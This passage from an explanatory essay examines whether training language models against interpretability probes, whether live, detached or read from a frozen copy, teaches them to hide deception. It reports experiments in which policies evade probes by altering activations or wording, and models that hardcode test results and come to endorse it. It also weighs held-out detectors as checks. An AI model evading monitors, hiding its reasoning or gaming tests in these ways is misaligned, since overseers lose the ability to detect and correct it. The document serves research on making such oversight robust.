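A policy can hide a false claim by representing the same sentence differently, or by writing a different sentence that the probe misjudges. An attached score directly rewards the first method, while with a detached score it can arise only as a side effect of training. Taufeeque and colleagues prove that, for policy-gradient methods in general, a probe penalty in the reward puts no direct pressure on the activations.

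Gupta and Jenner measured both kinds of hiding in *RL-Obfuscation*. They rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed, without passing a gradient through the probe. When they ran the same answers through the models from before and after training, about 30% of the evasion remained. That part came from changed activations, and the rest presumably from changed wording. The test was severe because models could earn full reward only by giving harmful answers, the behaviour that the probe detected.

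A frozen copy gives no reward for that 30%. It also changes how Mowshowitz's rule applies. If the copy scores only the final answer, the reward is a function of X alone, and the rule taken literally allows it. If the scored text includes the model's reasoning, the training is on M, as with Parekh and Goyal's padding filter, whose frozen copy scored each step of the reasoning. The policy then gets no reward for changing its activations, but it can get more reward by changing the reasoning that people read to find out what it is doing.

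A frozen copy would probably do little to reassure Yudkowsky. The same list argues that a strategically aware system can choose its visible outputs to deceive its overseers, and a frozen copy reads only those outputs. The experiments on small open models can't settle a claim about such systems.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, say an advantage of probes is that they reward good internal processes as well as good outputs. They also warn that a monitor used as a training target may stop being reliable. A frozen copy avoids most of that risk but also gives up the advantage, because it doesn't score the policy's own activations.

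### When honesty is the easier route

The objection assumes that training will find ways to hide, which is an empirical claim. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, questions it in a February 2026 post, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route, so a detector has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well. If there is also an honest way, the detector only has to be harder to break than the honest way is to learn.

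This fits several of the results so far. A model can fairly easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise, which may be why Prasad and colleagues saw successful corrections rise. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, the model had no honest way to get the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that honest policies became more likely when they raised both the penalty for detection and the penalty for departing from the starting model. When both penalties were high enough, the honest policies passed the tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to cheat. The second penalty helps because the starting model rarely writes either the cheat or the contorted explanation that disguises it.

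The probe's initial accuracy also matters. Suppose that 16 of 32 sampled answers cheat, and the probe catches 15 of them and flags no honest answers. Of the 17 answers that escape the penalty, 16 are honest, so the first update mostly reinforces honesty. But if the undetected cheat always passes the tests and honest attempts pass only a third of the time, the cheat receives three times as much reward per answer on average. It becomes more common with each update until the policy gets better at the task or the penalty for departing from the starting model stops the increase. An accurate probe therefore gives the policy more time to learn to solve the task honestly, but that may not be enough. Freezing the probe only keeps it from getting worse in the meantime.

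### Two ways to lose a detector

The premise that hiding from the training signal also defeats the check can be read in two ways. Training may change the score the detector gives to the same text, or it may leave those scores unchanged but lead the policy to produce texts that the detector scores incorrectly.

The experiments comparing live and frozen readers mostly measured the first kind of loss, which was severe with an attached score and small with a detached score or a frozen copy. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this loss can also occur without training on the detector. They trained models on coding tasks where a length penalty made hardcoding the expected result the best strategy. General deception probes, fitted on other kinds of data, fell from an AUROC of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. This happened with no probe in the reward, and adding a probe penalty did not increase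 the drift. A new probe fitted on examples from the same task still detected the hardcoding perfectly.

The general probes failed even though the training had followed Mowshowitz's rule. After training, the models also endorsed hardcoding as acceptable in 45–65% of responses, up from 10–40%. The models may therefore have stopped representing hardcoding as deceptive, in which case the probes' readings were correct.

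The second kind of loss affects frozen readers too. In the earlier example of semantic evasion, the reader at first caught 80% of false claims (40 of every 50). Its detection rate fell to 7% (4 of every 61) after strong optimisation (β = 0.1) and to 60% after milder optimisation (β = 0.4).

A test on a fixed set of transcripts can't reveal this loss, because it leaves out the texts the policy has learned to write. Wong and colleagues saw something like it in their biography task, where the probe's recall on hallucinating biographies that emerged during training was less than half its recall on those in its calibration data. The probe was live, so drift may explain part of the drop.

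A commenter on Nanda's post guesses that detached rewards may be worse for probes than attached ones, because a gradient through a probe will mostly disable that one probe, whereas reinforcement learning will teach the model to think in ways that escape many probes. The results of Fel and colleagues on fixed texts point the other way, since the attached score damaged probes at most layers and the detached score damaged them little. The guess could still be right on new texts, because a sentence worded to get an innocent score from one probe may well get one from others.

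| Question | Attached score | Detached live score | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training reward hiding in activations? | Yes, directly | Not directly, but later rounds reward shifts that happen to help | No |
| Does it reward hiding in text? | Yes, if the score also enters the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Does the original probe still score the same texts correctly? | Much less well | Mostly, though with large losses in some runs | Mostly, though ordinary training can degrade it |
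| Will it still catch the policy's new misbehaviour? | Not reliably | Not reliably | Not reliably |

### Internals as a held-out test

Another part of the objection applies whether or not the model hides anything. A developer who trains on a measure can no longer use it to find out whether training worked, just as a teacher who drills pupils on the exam questions learns little from their marks. A commenter replying to Nanda points out that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and after that the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the commenter thinks an obvious possibility is that the internals are now obfuscated, and sees no further measure to check them against.

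A frozen-copy reward does weaken this test. In the semantic evasion example, a clean reading was originally five times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. After strong optimisation, it was only 1.07 times as likely, so a clean reading would tell a developer almost nothing. This is true whether the developer reads the concept from the frozen copy or, if the policy's representations have hardly drifted, from the policy itself. The reward weakens the probe's evidence about one concept, by an amount that depends on how hard the policy trains against the probe.

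The held-out test also gives less protection when it is used repeatedly, because a developer will presumably respond when a model fails. Suppose that 20% of the models a company might train are aligned, 70% are misaligned and caught by the test, and 10% are misaligned and missed. If the company discards each model that fails and trains another, it will eventually release a model that passes. That model is misaligned with probability 10/(20 + 10), or 33%. To give a better result, training on the reading only has to leave fewer than 33% of models misaligned and undetected, rather than fewer than 10%.

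Training compares less well if developers do more than discard models that fail. In the example, the test reports a problem 70% of the time, and the developers can then investigate the cause and change the method. A company that trains on the reading loses many of those warnings. Even discarding models without investigation applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning, because developers choose once per model rather than once per group of answers.

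Nanda calls the test-set worry the strongest concern about this research, but he doesn't think anyone has settled whether interpretability is useful as a test. He says that he doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and that Anthropic had only recently begun mentioning interpretability in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), in ways he considers experimental. Developers who accept the objection would therefore be protecting a test that may not work yet. That weakens the case against small experiments, but has little bearing on whether a frontier company should adopt the training before better detectors exist.

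### Keeping other detectors in reserve

The usual answer to the worry about held-out tests is to train with some tools and test with others. Thomas McGrath, co-founder and chief scientist of Goodfire, makes this case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay Goodfire published on 5 February 2026. Intentional design is his term for using interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. He agrees that a developer who uses interpretability tools for both training and testing faces "a real tension", but argues that the two call for different tools anyway. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, while a test before release can be slow and use much more. He suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods for training, with activation oracles and interpretability agents reserved for testing.

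Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath prefers them for testing because they are highly expressive. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so they could all fail on a model that breaks it. But Li and colleagues found a different weakness in methods of the same family as activation oracles, whose answers often reflected the knowledge of the model doing the describing. An oracle that merely inferred the policy's state from the policy's words would miss anything those words don't reveal.

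McGrath also cites the frozen-copy reward as evidence that naive worries can be wrong. He writes that the method withstood billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that, to his surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations on the trained policy. This is good evidence that drift didn't make the original probe stop working, but it doesn't show that a reserve test is independent of the reward. McGrath says all the proposed solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

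How much a reserve probe helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the training probe. After strong optimisation, 61% of one policy's claims are false. If the reserve probe also catches 80% of false claims but errs independently, it will catch about 49 of every 61 false claims. If it misses the same kinds of claims as the training probe, it will catch 4. A probe on another layer of the same network is a weak reserve. It may protect against a shift at one layer, but a falsehood that the network represents as true will probably look true at every layer. Probes trained on the same grader's labels also learn the grader's mistakes, so a second probe fitted to the labels used for RLFR could not expose a systematic error by Gemini.

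A stronger reserve would use different labels and, for a frozen reader, a different network. Nanda also suggests that a developer could hold back whole concepts from training. He expects training a model to write tidier code to do less damage than training it not to cheat, because a penalty on cheating might weaken the detection of deception in general. The penalty can't directly suppress the representation of deception in a frozen copy, but the policy may still learn to describe its cheating in terms that don't trigger a deception probe.

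### Whether to refit the detector

Nanda worries more about training that regularly refits its probe than about training with a fixed one. If the probe is fixed, he expects that developers could probably fit a new one afterwards. Refitting it every hundred steps would push the model towards representations that no probe can read, although he concedes that it would probably make the training more effective. Both options are live readers, because even his "frozen probe" reads a changing network.

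A commenter questioned the distinction. After training with a probe, the model might represent the concept as before, represent it differently but in a form a new probe can find, or represent it in a form no such probe can find. Nanda accepts the risk of the third outcome in the first round. The commenter saw no reason for the next round to be riskier if the model only moved the concept in the first, since a model that shifted its representation in a simple way will probably do so again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on whether the concept can be read at all.

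The evidence from Fel and colleagues partly supports each side. Frequently removing a feature produced a nonlinear encoding in their simulated network, but refitting the probe after every update did not produce one in their language models. Both experiments passed gradients into the network that held the concept. The dispute mostly doesn't apply to a frozen copy. Refitting the probe on the policy's recent text changes which texts earn a reward, and the policy can make the copy's activations harder to read only by writing text that the copy represents poorly.

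### Ordinary reward models

Companies already train language models on numbers read from a network's activations, since a reward model is typically a language model with a linear layer on its final activations. Another reply beneath Nanda's post calls this "basically just a probe" and concludes that such training is practical and has not done anything very bad to interpretability. Byrnes also accepts that there is no sharp line between a probe and an extra output layer.

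The comparison works well for a frozen reader. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy against a separate reward model, and for any given version of that model, the score depended only on the text. The human judges rewarded their summarisers for copying whole sentences, a habit that resembles hiding in text. Anyone who accepts this kind of training has no special reason to reject a frozen concept reader for looking inside a network.

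The reply works much less well for a live reader. Reward models read their own activations, not the policy's, so their record is not evidence of what happens when the policy can change the reading. The reply also cites no measurements of how well probes worked before and after such training.

The comparison also doesn't answer the worry about held-out tests. A company that trains on human preferences doesn't usually plan to use the same preference score to check whether the model is scheming, so it loses little by training on it. A deception probe is valuable mainly for checking that. Freezing the network makes the probe work more like a reward model, but by training on it the company still gives up a detector it may have wanted to keep as a held-out test.

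### Who has to show what

Nanda accuses critics of an isolated demand for rigour. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. A commenter replies that companies get the burden of proof backwards, because they tend to assume a useful method is harmless until someone shows that it causes obfuscation. The commenter says this happened with training on the chain of thought. Nanda thinks obfuscation would be easy to demonstrate and calls doing so a high priority, but he adds that critics would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or breaks an important tool.

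They also disagreed about how soon the question will become practical. Nanda expected the engineering work to deter frontier companies unless the gains were large, while a commenter estimated that it would take a few days. A detached or frozen reading is easier to implement, as Nanda conceded, because the program can compute it in a separate pass after sampling.

Part of the dispute concerned Goodfire's business. One critic believed that the company planned to charge frontier developers for help with training on internals. Nanda doubted it, and McGrath confirmed on the same forum, LessWrong, that the work was one of several directions and not crucial to the company's profits. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico and demonstrated it with a reproduction of RLFR. That doesn't contradict McGrath, but it gives customers access to the method.

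The announcement revived the argument on LessWrong. One long review of the evidence that month concluded that developers should be free to train on any proxy for alignment, including internals, as long as they keep measures uncorrelated with it for validation. It credits the best version of this condition to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, who also rules out training on anything similar to the measure kept for validation. The review warns that two measures can be correlated because they degrade together or because they share blind spots, and that developers have no simple way to measure either. A shorter post on the forum proposes instead that developers explain why the features they train on would survive optimisation better than the misbehaviour they want to remove, and predicts that most will have no explanation.

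A frozen reader does well on part of the shorter post's test, because the policy's updates can't change the features. As for the review's condition, a frozen reader prevents the training reward from degrading several detectors together through the policy's activations, but it doesn't remove the blind spots they share. A developer could measure those blind spots by training against one probe on a frozen copy, then checking how many of the policy's remaining failures a second probe catches. The second probe would be fitted to independent labels on another network. None of the experiments compared earlier included that check.
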